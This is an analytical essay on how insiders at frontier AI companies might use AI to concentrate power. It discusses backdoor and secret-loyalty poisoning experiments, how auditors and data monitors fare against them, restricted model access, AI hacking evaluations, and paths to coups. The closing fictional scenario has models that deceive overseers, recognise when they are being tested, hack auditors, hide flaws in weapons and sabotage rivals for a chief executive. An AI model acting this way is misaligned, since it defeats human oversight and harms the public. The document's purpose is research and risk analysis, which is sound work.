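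A 2025 study by Souly and colleagues found that about 250 bad documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Success depended on the number of bad documents, not their share of the training data. Banerjee and Aarne take this to suggest that a small number could poison a model of any size, but that is an extrapolation, since 13 billion parameters is small for a frontier model. The backdoor also only produced a set response to a set cue. Still, 250 documents is few enough that a single employee could slip them in.

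Lamerton and Roger built the first models with something closer to a secret loyalty. They trained open models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. In new conversations that met these conditions, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at every model size. When the conversation was about a different politician, it appeared at most once in 100 cases.

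The researchers then tested whether auditors could find the loyalty by talking to the models, without access to their inner workings. They tried five methods, including asking outright, and varied how much the auditors knew:

| What the auditors knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Only that a model may have a hidden aim or a secret loyalty | 0% |
| Also the circumstances that set it off | 0% |
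| Who benefits, but not the circumstances | 0% to 17%, depending on method and model |

The last row understates an auditor's chances, because its percentages refer to single answers and an auditor who knows whom to suspect can keep asking. Direct questioning about the right politician produced at least three revealing answers out of 30 at each of the three sizes, while the untrained models produced none. At a frontier AI company the list of suspects is short, and the chief executive would be near the top. But when Lamerton and Roger diluted the same kind of training data with much more harmless text, direct questioning produced at most one revealing answer in 30.

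False alarms are also a problem. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the circumstances, the smallest loyal model showed the behaviour in 40% of audits, but its untrained version produced similar-looking behaviour in 70%. An executive accused on such evidence could reasonably say that it proved nothing.

Checking the training data worked better. A separate AI model read 100 random conversations from each diluted dataset and rated how worrying they were. When bad examples made up 12.5% of the data, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were bad. At 3.125%, one of the three with the highest rating was bad. The two samples would have contained about 12 and 3 bad conversations, so the monitoring model probably missed more than half of them, but finding one is enough to start an investigation.

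These experiments fall well short of what Forethought describes. The models had one narrow way of serving their politician, and they didn't plan, wait for an opportunity or pass the loyalty on. They were also much smaller than frontier models. The same experiment gives some support to the view that loyalty takes more data than a backdoor. A simple backdoor worked every time after 896 training examples, whereas the loyalty needed about 60,000 to reach 70%. But Lamerton and Roger did not look for the smallest dataset that would work, and they expect that a well-resourced attacker with better data could produce a more reliable loyalty.

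*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a catastrophe requires three things at once: training must make the model loyal, the loyalty must stay concealed, and the model must be capable enough to do great harm. Defenders therefore need to prevent only one of these. They can check the training data, examine the model's internal activity, monitor its use, or restrict who may change the training pipeline. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that the pipeline restrictions also cover executives, which is essential because an insider may control the other defences. The agenda cites an experiment in which 32 bad examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety monitor.

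### Exclusive access

Exclusive access exists when only a few people can use AI much stronger than what everyone else has. The small number of users is a problem even if the model has no hidden loyalty and treats them all alike.

Forethought expects access to frontier AI to narrow in two ways. Fewer companies may be able to compete at the frontier, and fewer people may have full access within each company. A company might reasonably keep a model with dangerous skills from the public, and then from most of its staff, though senior executives could exempt themselves. Researchers now need access to do their jobs, but they would no longer need it once AI did the research. A handful of leaders might then be the only people with full access to an enormous AI workforce, and outsiders might not know how capable it was.

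The few would need to control who may use the model, any monitoring of their own use, and enough computers. The computers matter because a model does better when it can spend longer on a problem. On one mathematics test, the score of OpenAI's o1 model rose from about 20% to about 80% as it used more computing power for each question. Two people with the same model can therefore have very different capabilities if one of them decides who gets the computing power.

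Forethought recommends that companies share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups and disclose how they use their computers and what their internal models can do. Sharing a dangerous capability, such as hacking, prevents exclusive access but makes ordinary misuse more likely.

### How many copies one company could run

Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run somewhere between a million and ten billion copies of a system as capable as a human expert. The calculation starts with a projection by the research group Epoch AI that the largest company will have computing power equivalent to 100 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Each chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the company is assumed to get 40% of that in practice:

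10⁸ × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 = 8 × 10²², or roughly 10²³ operations a second.

Estimates of the computation in a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work, dividing 10²³ by these figures gives the number of copies. A copy can also work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times as many as the 1,800 or so of an average American worker. The world has about 20 million full-time research and development workers for comparison:

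| Operations a second per copy | Copies | Equivalent human workers | Compared with the world's research workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | 5 million | One quarter |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 500 million | 25 times |
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | 50 billion | 2,500 times |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 10,000, entirely because of uncertainty about the brain. The brain may also be the wrong basis for the estimate. A language model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. Suppose an expert-level model had a trillion active parameters and produced ten tokens a second. It would need 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, and the company could run about 4 billion copies. This is near the top of the range, the end Forethought also finds more plausible. But if the model had to write 100 times as much text to match one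 person's work, the figure would fall to 40 million.

Other inputs are doubtful too. The number of chips is a projection, and 40% is probably optimistic for chips generating text, since they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. The calculation also treats copies as interchangeable with workers. A million copies of one system may all make the same mistake, and they can't make a physical experiment finish sooner. Running each copy ten times faster would help with urgent work, but the same chips could then run only a tenth as many copies.

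For an insider, the most important input is his share of the company's computers. The calculation assumes he has all of them, although the company also needs them to train new models and serve its customers. If he could divert 1% without anyone asking questions, he would have between 10,000 and 100 million copies. Even 10,000 would amount to a large organisation with no employees who might talk. The exact number therefore matters less to him than whether anyone else can see how he uses the computers.

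### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

A gap in access between insiders and the public opened in early 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company gave its staff an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. In tests, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. It gave access for defensive security work to the launch partners of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. It also extended access to more than 40 other organisations.

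According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the initial partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. On 2 June the company announced it would add about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. A week later it released Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as its first Mythos-level model for general use. Anthropic's staff had access to a model of this class 15 weeks before the public did, and for the first six of those weeks most partners had no access either.

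The gap closed only partly in June. Fable 5 was one of two forms of a new model, and Anthropic blocked it from high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic removed the relevant blocks from the other form, Mythos 5, and gave it only to a small number of trusted partners. The public had gained access to similar general ability but not to the skills that had prompted the restriction, which would be among the most useful to somebody planning to seize power.

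This was still not exclusive access in Forethought's sense. Anthropic let its staff use the model widely, and dozens of large organisations, including some of its competitors, could use it too. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. There were also good reasons to give defenders a head start.

The greater worry is how much Anthropic could decide for itself. Its safety policy did not require the restriction, so the company was free to choose whether to restrict the model, which partners to admit and when to stop. Less scrupulous leaders could have used the same security argument to keep the model for themselves.

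Government intervention doesn't necessarily widen access to a company's models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, and lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. The order showed that a government can overrule a company's leaders, but while it lasted, it also reduced the number of people inside Anthropic who could see what the models were doing.

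### How the three reinforce one another

Singular loyalty makes secret loyalty easier to create. A chief executive who asks human engineers to plant a hidden loyalty has to trust every one of them. If he has first replaced them with AI systems that openly obey him, he can order those systems to do it instead. The company might have approved the open loyalty as a harmless productivity measure.

Exclusive access helps with both singular and secret loyalty. Forethought points out that a leader with the best AI adviser could ask it how to get obedient systems into an army and which existing systems would follow him in a crisis. The second question is hard because an army would probably never have trained its systems on coup attempts, so nobody could be sure how they would respond. An insider with much better AI than the auditors could also plant a loyalty that the auditors had no way to find.

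Secret loyalty can give one person exclusive access to a model's best work, even if thousands of people use the same model. A secretly loyal model could give its principal full help and everyone else slightly worse help. It could also give the principal's opponents poor advice, and deliberately do badly in tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

The remedies can conflict. Restricting access to the training pipeline makes it harder for a lone employee to plant a secret loyalty in a model, but it also leaves fewer people who could catch the chief executive doing so. A company can avoid some of this conflict by separating the right to change a model from the right to inspect it. For example, it could let very few people change the training code but let many read it, including some whom the chief executive can't dismiss.

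## Political, military, economic and ideological aims and the path to each

A chief executive whose models secretly obey him could use them to try to gain control of an army, a government or a large share of the world's wealth, or to shape the beliefs of the people who consult them. These aims match the four sources of social power that the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished in *The Sources of Social Power*, a four-volume history published between 1986 and 2013.

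Mann traces ideological power to people's need for meaning, shared norms and ritual. Economic power comes from organising how people extract, make, distribute and consume goods. Military power is the organisation of concentrated, lethal violence. Political power is the central regulation of life within a territory, which today mostly means the state. Mann does not think any of the four ultimately decides the rest, whereas Marx thought the economy did. Mann also separates military from political power, because an army has its own organisation even when it is legally under the government. The sociologist Gianfranco Poggi has defended the older scheme, which has no separate category for military power. Mann's version is more useful for analysing coups, since in a coup at least part of the army stops obeying the government.

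AI affects political, military, economic and ideological power because each has so far needed many people who could refuse to cooperate. Generals need soldiers, owners need workers, rulers need officials, and anyone with a creed to spread needs preachers, teachers or journalists. An insider who could replace one of these groups with AI might then use the power he gained to get another kind, though this is unreliable, since a billionaire can pay for a candidate's whole campaign and still see her lose.

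### Motive, aim and means

An insider's motive for seeking power, his aim and his route to it are separate matters, though people often confuse them. He may act from vanity, from a conviction that he knows how the world should be run, or from fear that someone worse will win, a fear OpenAI's founders discussed in emails in 2017. None of these motives implies a particular aim. An insider who fears a rival might want to command an army, or might just as easily want to set the values of every model his company sells.

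An insider can pursue the same aim through different kinds of power. For example, a founder with the political aim of controlling a government could fund candidates (economic power), use his company's models to persuade voters (ideological power), or surround the parliament with drones (military power).

People trying to stop an insider from seizing power can rarely check his motive, and he may be wrong about it himself. His methods are easier to watch because they leave traces such as contracts, computing bills and changes to the training code. His motive still matters because it affects who will help him and whether he will stop once he has what he first wanted.

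### The military path

80,000 Hours describes three ways to gain control of enough military AI for a coup. An official could insist that the army's systems obey him personally. A company leader could plant a secret loyalty in models that the army later uses. Someone with a strong lead in hacking could break into many systems at once and use or disable them. 80,000 Hours also describes a more speculative route, in which a group with an overwhelming advantage in AI labour rapidly builds a secret force.

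For a chief executive, a coup by secret loyalty would go roughly like this:

1. His company gets so far ahead of its competitors that the army has few other suppliers to choose from.
2. The army puts the company's models in charge of weapons, and its tests miss the loyalty.
3. On a day he chooses, the weapons stop obeying their commanders and surround the government.
4. The remaining human troops decide not to fight.

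Hacking would replace the first two steps with a break-in, which takes less patience but has to work on many systems at about the same time, before anybody disconnects them. The third step may not need to look like a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar suggests that the plotter would never have to seize a radio station, because the loyal systems could ignore some orders and follow others.

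The radio station matters because it affects the fourth step. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist, studied coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 for his book *Seizing Power*, and spent hundreds of hours interviewing people about seven attempts in Ghana. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do whatever the others are going to do, though people tend to think of it as a battle won by the stronger side or an election won by the more popular one. Most of the officers he interviewed told him they backed the side they expected to win, for their own sake and their soldiers', and that their own politics had little to do with the choice, according to a review in War on the Rocks.

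Suppose an officer thinks a coup will succeed with probability p. Joining is worth 1 to him if the coup succeeds, because he gets promoted, and −3 if it fails, because he goes to prison or worse. Staying loyal is worth −1 if the coup succeeds, because he loses his post, and 0 if it fails. On average, joining is worth p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, and staying loyal is worth −p. He should join if 4p − 3 is greater than −p, which means if p is above 0.6. If these values are the same for every officer, a broadcast that raises their shared estimate of p from 0.5 to 0.7 wins over the entire army without any fighting or any change in their opinion of the government.

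Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable, which Singh calls "making a fact". They bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already defected, according to Australian Outlook. The bluff works because officers on the ground can't easily tell how a coup is going, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out.

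Advanced AI could change this game in several ways. The threat of prison can't deter an autonomous weapon, so it has no p. In a partly automated army, a few hundred disloyal machines might matter mainly as evidence, because a colonel who sees them over the defence ministry will raise his own estimate. An insider whose models also handled the army's messages could tell every commander that all the others had joined. But officers who know that AI can fake a general's voice may stop believing any broadcast, and an officer with no information he trusts will probably stay in barracks. Such inaction could help either side, since it was most soldiers doing nothing that let the coups in Dahomey and Ghana succeed.

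A chief executive also has no military rank. Singh found that coups by higher-ranking officers were more likely to succeed, presumably because a general's claim to speak for the army is easier to believe. An executive would need a general's support or a convincing order from the head of state.

Singh's evidence comes largely from places where coups were common. Between 1950 and 2000, 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 67% of those in Latin America had at least one attempt. An officer in a mature democracy has hardly ever seen a coup succeed, so his estimate of p would start close to zero. This low estimate is probably the biggest obstacle on the military path, and it will remain an obstacle as long as human soldiers could defeat the machines. Public opinion may be a weaker obstacle than it seems. The reviewer at Good Authority once predicted that another coup in Lesotho was unlikely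 because most citizens rejected military rule, and later admitted that this reasoning was wrong.

### How well AI can break into networks

Hacking is the most advanced of the capabilities a military takeover would need. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network that the UK AI Security Institute had built. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results for a much harder simulated network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that the institute spent five months building it with a security firm and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Three OpenAI models attempted it:

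| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks. Twelve successes in a row don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed, because a model with a 78% success rate would also succeed in all 12 attempts about one time in 20.

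The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. An ordinary customer can't switch those safeguards off, so the result is less relevant to them, but an insider with a helpful-only model would be in the same position as the testers. An insider might also have a head start if his company already ran software on the target's network. The lack of defenders is the most serious limitation, because a government under attack would have people trying to remove the intruder.

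Results from tests on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge rated Elite. Even so, the Security Institute agrees with OpenAI that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold. Under OpenAI's definition, one way to meet the threshold is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

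To command an army, an intruder in a company's network would still have to reach weapons that may not be connected to any outside network, work out how to control them, and keep control while their operators tried to cut the power. But *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a small group wouldn't need overwhelming force if it could cause targeted disruption at the right moment. Blocking the army's communications for six hours might keep loyal officers from finding one another.

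The essay also predicts that these hacking skills will spread quickly to competing companies and eventually to models that anyone can download. Many more people could then cause disruption, but the insider would lose their special advantage because defenders would have the same tools.

### The political path

Democratic backsliding can happen without weapons, but someone in office has to sign the orders. An insider at an AI company would have to win office, put an ally there, or offer his models to a ruler who wants to stay in power. He could then help remove the checks on that ruler one at a time. Forethought expects the best AI to be useful for political strategy, propaganda and finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards.

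A model could read every statute, court ruling and parliamentary rule in the country to find powers that nobody has used for decades. It could then plan the order in which to use them, so that each step looked minor and the courts had no time to rule on one before the next. Meanwhile, other copies would try to win over the people whose votes mattered. 80,000 Hours imagines an intensive campaign tailored to each member of Congress, with offers of money and superhuman help with re-election. The ruler would also replace officials with AI systems that obeyed him, so that few people in a position to object would be left by the time he cancelled an election.

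Hadshar describes a gentler version, in which elections continue. Small groups inside the parties still choose the candidates, but they increasingly leave the work to AI systems from large technology companies, and those systems favour candidates the companies like. Voters have no jobs and choose whoever promises the best handouts. People go along with this because they are getting richer, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

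This path requires AI that is clearly better at strategy and persuasion than the AI the opposition uses. Nobody knows whether AI persuasion can get that good. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that people's defences may already be fairly strong and that AI may not be much more persuasive than humans. Even if a model could draft a brilliant plan, an unforeseen court ruling or scandal might decide the political outcome.

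An insider's most likely obstacle is his partner, the ruler. The ruler commands the police and can have the executive arrested. The executive can only threaten to withdraw his models, and the ruler can respond by ordering soldiers to occupy a data centre. The executive could protect himself by building a secret loyalty into the government's systems, but he would then be betraying the ruler, whose approval he needs. He may also run out of time, because weakening a democracy by legal means usually takes years and a company's lead over its competitors may last only months.

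### The economic path

A company could become so rich that no government could risk opposing it. Today's companies are far from that point. According to 80,000 Hours, no company earns as much as 1% of world output, and no country earns more than a quarter.

Hadshar thinks AI would strengthen the link between money and power because it makes money much easier to turn into labour. A billionaire who wants more done today has to find people who are skilled and willing enough to do it, and beyond a certain size an organisation gains little by adding more people. With AI, he could buy computers, run more copies of the AI, and use the money they earn to buy more computers. The speed of this growth would be limited by how fast chips and power stations could be built, as Hadshar partly concedes, but it would still be much faster than raising a new generation of workers.

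The most extreme outcome is what 80,000 Hours calls "outgrowing the world", in which one company becomes much richer than everyone else combined. How long this would take depends on how much faster the company grows than the rest of the economy. Suppose it starts with 1% of world output and everyone else together grows by 3% a year. The ratio of its output to theirs starts at 1 to 99. If the company grows at a rate g, that ratio rises each year by a factor of (1 + g)/1.03, so the company overtakes the rest of the world after ln 99 / ln((1 + g)/1.03) years. Reaching 99% of world output takes twice as long:

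| The company's growth each year | Years until it outproduces everyone else combined | Years until it has 99% of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 39 |
| 100% | 7 | 14 |
| 900% | 2 | 4 |

A start-up can grow tenfold in a year, but a company that already produced 1% of world output would find this much harder. It would need ten times as many factories, mines and power stations, mostly from suppliers who could raise their prices to take a share of the gains. Even in the bottom row, the company would have to keep its lead for two years, at least twice as long as Anthropic expected its lead with Claude Mythos Preview to last. Competition is therefore the most likely obstacle, unless using AI to improve AI widens the lead automatically.

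Governments are also unlikely to let a company outgrow them. They can tax it, break it up or nationalise it, and they will have most of the soldiers until very late in the process. A company would do better to make the government depend on it first. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex AI holds three of the nine seats on a US government council that oversees AI, and also supplies the council's AI advisers. AI companies soon provide most of the federal government's tax revenue. When the president proposes to block one of Apex's mergers, the council's economic models predict a collapse and victory for China, and the proposal goes no further. Apex's leaders take power without a coup, and so gradually that it would be hard to say when it happened.

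The leading company could also seek power through space. If it were the first to reach resources beyond Earth and could defend them, it might keep them indefinitely. 80,000 Hours doubts whether being first would give such an advantage, and the company would still have to launch its rockets from some country's territory.

The economic path also leaves open who inside the company would benefit. Extra revenue normally belongs to the shareholders, and a chief executive who owned 2% of the company would get 2% of it. The company's economic dominance would give him power only if he also controlled the company.

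### The ideological path

More than a billion people use AI, and many of them ask it about their health, their marriages and how to vote. An insider who chose the models' values could influence more people than any newspaper owner ever has. It might be enough if the models treated his opponents' arguments as slightly less persuasive, or mentioned them last, even if nobody became convinced that he was right.

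To do this, he would need authority over the document that describes the model's behaviour, or access to the scoring used in post-training. He would choose a slant small enough to pass the company's tests and wait while people came to rely on the model's advice. The slant could spread to other models if their developers trained them on this model's answers. If the slant affected what people thought of AI companies, it could also weaken support for the laws and investigations that might expose him.

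Even a tiny effect could matter in an election. Suppose 150 million people vote, 60% of them consult the model, and it moves 1% of those from one candidate to the other. Each of these 900,000 people takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 1.8 million votes. That is 1.2 percentage points, which is more than the winning margin in some elections.

The slant would be hard to hide if people could test the model freely. If a model favoured one candidate in 51% of its answers when it should split them evenly, an auditor who asked about 20,000 times would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting the difference. That many answers would cost little to generate. But the auditor must know which question to ask, and few political questions have an answer as easy to score as the name of a candidate. It would be even harder to detect a model that gave one kind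 of person worse advice than another.

The most likely obstacle is that people also listen to other models and to each other. If one company's model praised its chief executive's politics, competitors would publish the evidence. 80,000 Hours thinks that interfering with what people know probably wouldn't concentrate power to an extreme degree by itself, but could make the other paths easier by keeping people from noticing them. Hadshar adds that interference may be unnecessary, because change could become too fast for people without the best AI to follow.

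The ideological path becomes a power grab when an insider hides the values he has given the model, or when people depend on the model so much that they couldn't change its values even if they knew what they were. Giving a model values can't be a power grab in itself, because any company that trains a model has to do it. A company that publishes its model's values lets customers and legislators object.

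### What AI cannot yet do

Each path depends on at least one capability that nobody had demonstrated by December 2026:

| Path | Missing capability |
|---|---|
| Military | Machines that can take and hold a capital city without human soldiers |
| Political | Persuasion that reliably wins over officials who know that someone is trying to persuade them |
| Economic | AI that can run research, factories and construction with hardly any people |
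| Ideological | A hidden slant that adapts to each user and survives retraining and outside tests |

A secretly loyal model that could wait, plan and pass its loyalty on to its successors would also make the military and political paths much easier. Researchers have so far built only narrow loyalties into fairly small models. Companies are probably working hardest on the capability the economic path needs, because customers would pay most for it. OpenAI's figures for its own research agents suggest that this capability is still some way off but getting closer quickly.

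### An insider who wants to prevent a catastrophe

Suppose a chief executive learns that a competitor is about to train a model that he believes will escape human control. The government doesn't believe him. He uses his own company's unreleased model to break into the competitor's data centres and destroy the model, then monitors every other developer so nobody can try again.

He acts out of fear, perhaps mixed with real concern for everyone else. His aim is political, since he wants to decide what other people may build, and his means are a private form of military power. If he destroyed one model and then turned himself in, he would have committed a serious crime without seizing lasting power, because a court could still punish him and the competitor could start again. His continuing surveillance makes his actions a power grab, even if his reason is good, because others can no longer check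 him.

80,000 Hours allows that someone might take power reluctantly, as a lesser evil than letting others race to build unsafe AI, and that such a ruler might be unusually competent. It also accepts that a developer without competitors would have less reason to neglect safety. But it argues that regulation, international agreements and technical work could reduce the same dangers without a dictator, and that the struggle to become the only developer could make everyone more reckless.

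The plan may also cause the catastrophe he fears. A reader's comment on the online version of Forethought's report on coups points out that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI to do it, and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. If the chief executive worries that advanced models might turn on humanity, he would be giving his own model weapons, secrecy and an excuse to ignore everyone else. The plan makes more sense if he fears a different danger, such as an engineered pandemic, because a reliable model under his control might reduce that risk.

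He would then have to decide when to give the power back. The Roman republic appointed dictators for at most six months, and the limit worked for centuries, partly because other people could enforce it. The danger from AI has no obvious end date, and only he could declare it over, though he would lose power by doing so. An emergency measure could fall outside the definition of a power grab if he gave someone else a way to end it that he couldn't block.

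### An insider who wants AI itself to rule

An insider might also want power for an AI system rather than for himself. This idea is now publicly disputed. Mills (2026) reports in Axios, citing people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, that some of the company's employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars. They argue that if the machine makes fewer fatal mistakes, insisting on a human driver means more people die.

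The article also collects remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026, he said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. In a 2024 essay, he suggested that AI systems in a future economy might distribute resources according to what they think people should be rewarded for, perhaps based on human values. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

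Leaders of other companies objected without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei himself then called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

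Amodei's distinction is reasonable, and his remark about life-critical cases fits it, since a hospital can stop using a diagnostic system. His remark about an economy run by AI fits less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he offered that only as one possibility. The objections came from competitors who gain if customers and politicians distrust Anthropic. Nothing in the dispute suggests that anyone intends to impose rule by AI on people who don't want it.

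An insider who intends to hand power to an AI out of conviction has a political aim, but he seems not to fit the classification because he doesn't plan to keep the power. If the AI follows values he gave it, this hardly matters, because he has made his own preferences permanent. 80,000 Hours warns that a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values long after his death. If the AI answers to nobody, including him, he holds power only until the handover. The handover is still a power grab, even though the AI ends up ruling, because he makes an irreversible decision for everyone else.

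A parliament that voted openly to let AI systems set interest rates, and kept the right to reverse the decision, would not be seizing power. Keeping that right usable would be hard, because after 20 years there might be nobody left who knew how to set interest rates.

### Whether power-seekers begin with moderate aims

An insider who seizes power may have started with modest aims, such as keeping his job, protecting the company from a regulator he considers incompetent, or staying ahead of a competitor he distrusts. On this view, the person most likely to seek power at an AI company is someone with ordinary aims who keeps finding that he needs a bit more control to achieve them.

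Many more executives have moderate aims than want to rule a country. It is also easier to recruit helpers for moderate aims. An engineer who would refuse to help with a coup might agree to turn off some logging so that a competitor can't learn the company's plans. Fear can also spread. 80,000 Hours warns of a scramble in which people who expect others to seize power try to do it first. Those people need not have wanted power at all.

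But the claim depends on how likely people with moderate aims are to attempt a power grab, as well as on how many of them there are. Suppose 100 insiders have enough access to make an attempt, of whom 95 have moderate aims and 5 would like to rule. If 1% of the moderates drift into an attempt and 20% of those who would like to rule make one, the expected numbers of attempts are 0.95 and 1, so the two groups are about equally dangerous. If 3% of the moderates drift into an attempt, they account for nearly three-quarters of all attempts. Nobody knows either rate, and a difference of two percentage points in the moderates' rate could decide whether the claim is true.

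80,000 Hours thinks people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, which would mean that most moderate, decent people stop somewhere along the way. The drift also takes time, and a plan that needs a secretly loyal model in several ministries is hard to carry out by accident. Drift therefore seems most plausible for the economic and ideological paths, where each step can pass for business, and least plausible for a military coup, which somebody has to decide on.

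Power-seekers' own statements are poor evidence of their aims, because plotters have every reason to call those aims limited. Their later actions are better evidence but can also mislead. Jerry Rawlings, one of the coup-makers in Singh's book, took power in Ghana in June 1979 and handed it to an elected government less than four months later. It would have been reasonable to conclude that autumn that his aims were limited. But he overthrew the same government on the last day of 1981 and stayed in power until 2001.

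## The chief executive

Of everyone at a frontier AI company, the chief executive comes closest to being able to seize power alone. He can already order most of the steps a plot would need, but he can't carry them out himself. Analysts worry about him mainly because AI workers might carry them out for him.

### What he commands and what he lacks

A chief executive hires, promotes and dismisses the heads of research, security and alignment (the work of giving models the goals their developers intend), and divides the budget and computing power among their teams. Unless the board steps in, the chief executive also makes the final decision on whether a model goes to customers, to selected partners or only to staff.

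The chief executive also speaks for the company to governments. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The same month, Dario Amodei promised in an essay that Anthropic would give evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. A chief executive can open his company to inspection with one announcement, and could presumably end that access almost as easily.

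Few chief executives could change a model themselves. Even a former researcher would probably struggle with a training pipeline that dozens of specialists keep rebuilding. Chief executives also answer to a board that can usually dismiss them, and they can't easily hide things from senior staff. The head of security would normally hear about a request to switch off monitoring, and the head of alignment would want to know why a training run had used unfamiliar data.

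His authority also comes from his post, so he could no longer order a training run if the board dismissed him. A secretly loyal model would keep serving him after he left, which could give him power that doesn't depend on the post.

### A scenario of a quiet takeover

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, published a story about a chief executive who becomes the effective ruler of the United States and much of the world. The group makes four assumptions:

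- Developers learn in time how to give AI systems the goals they intend.
- Checking what goals a system has remains harder, so nobody catches the plot.
- One company in one country has a commanding lead.
- The chief executive is hungry for power and acts when he sees an opportunity.

The group admits that the first two fit together awkwardly. If developers can't tell what goals a model has, they can't easily be sure they gave it the right ones.

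The story begins in July 2027 at a fictional company called OpenBrain, where hundreds of thousands of AI coders work around the clock. The chief executive founded it hoping to cure diseases and perhaps even death. He expects the next generation of models to make the government treat AI as a top priority, and fears that officials could then push him aside or, if they panicked, nationalise the company. He considers making the models secretly loyal to him, but he lacks the expertise and doesn't dare ask his engineers. Instead, he asks the company's current model, Agent-3. His copy is helpful-only, nobody monitors it, and it keeps no record of their conversations. Agent-3 tells him the main obstacle is a group of other AI models that watch the training pipeline and report suspicious activity to human staff.

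In August he gives the order. He already has many administrator permissions, some quietly collected over the past month. To get the rest, he tells a few submissive employees on the security and alignment teams that he is running a confidential investigation into insider threats. They believe him because the company has just discovered Chinese spies. With some of the monitors and logs switched off, copies of Agent-3 prepare a corrupted set of training examples and train the company's models on it. The next model, Agent-4, seems to follow OpenBrain's official rules but works for the chief executive, who hasn't yet decided what to do with it.

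Later that year, the president puts the company under a committee of officials and company representatives, and the chief executive loses his special access. This barely matters, because Agent-4 is still loyal to him. When other committee members consider taking more control for themselves, Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. It also makes its successor, Agent-5, loyal to the chief executive.

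In early 2028 Agent-5 and the committee persuade the government to combine all American AI projects. The president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to give OpenBrain its competitors' computers. The competitors' chief executives are suspicious and demand that their own AI systems audit Agent-5. But Agent-5 can detect when somebody is testing it and can disguise its inner workings or hack the auditors' equipment, so the audit finds nothing.

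By the end of 2028, Agent-5 works throughout the economy and the government. It develops smaller AI systems for autonomous weapons and hides flaws in them that the Pentagon misses. It also writes the chief executive's speeches, promotes flattering stories about him on social media, and sabotages his rivals at important moments. One of his allies wins the presidential election and makes him a special adviser. He could probably use the hidden flaws to stage a coup, but he doesn't need to. He replaces the president's other advisers with his own people until he holds the real power and the president is a figurehead. Chinese diplomats negotiate with him before they meet the president ceremonially.

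Members of the team put the probability that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over. For someone who thinks AI has a 30% chance of taking over, the overall probability falls to between 1.4% and 14%. The estimates would be higher if they included small groups. They are personal guesses, and the tenfold spread among close colleagues suggests that there is little evidence to go on.

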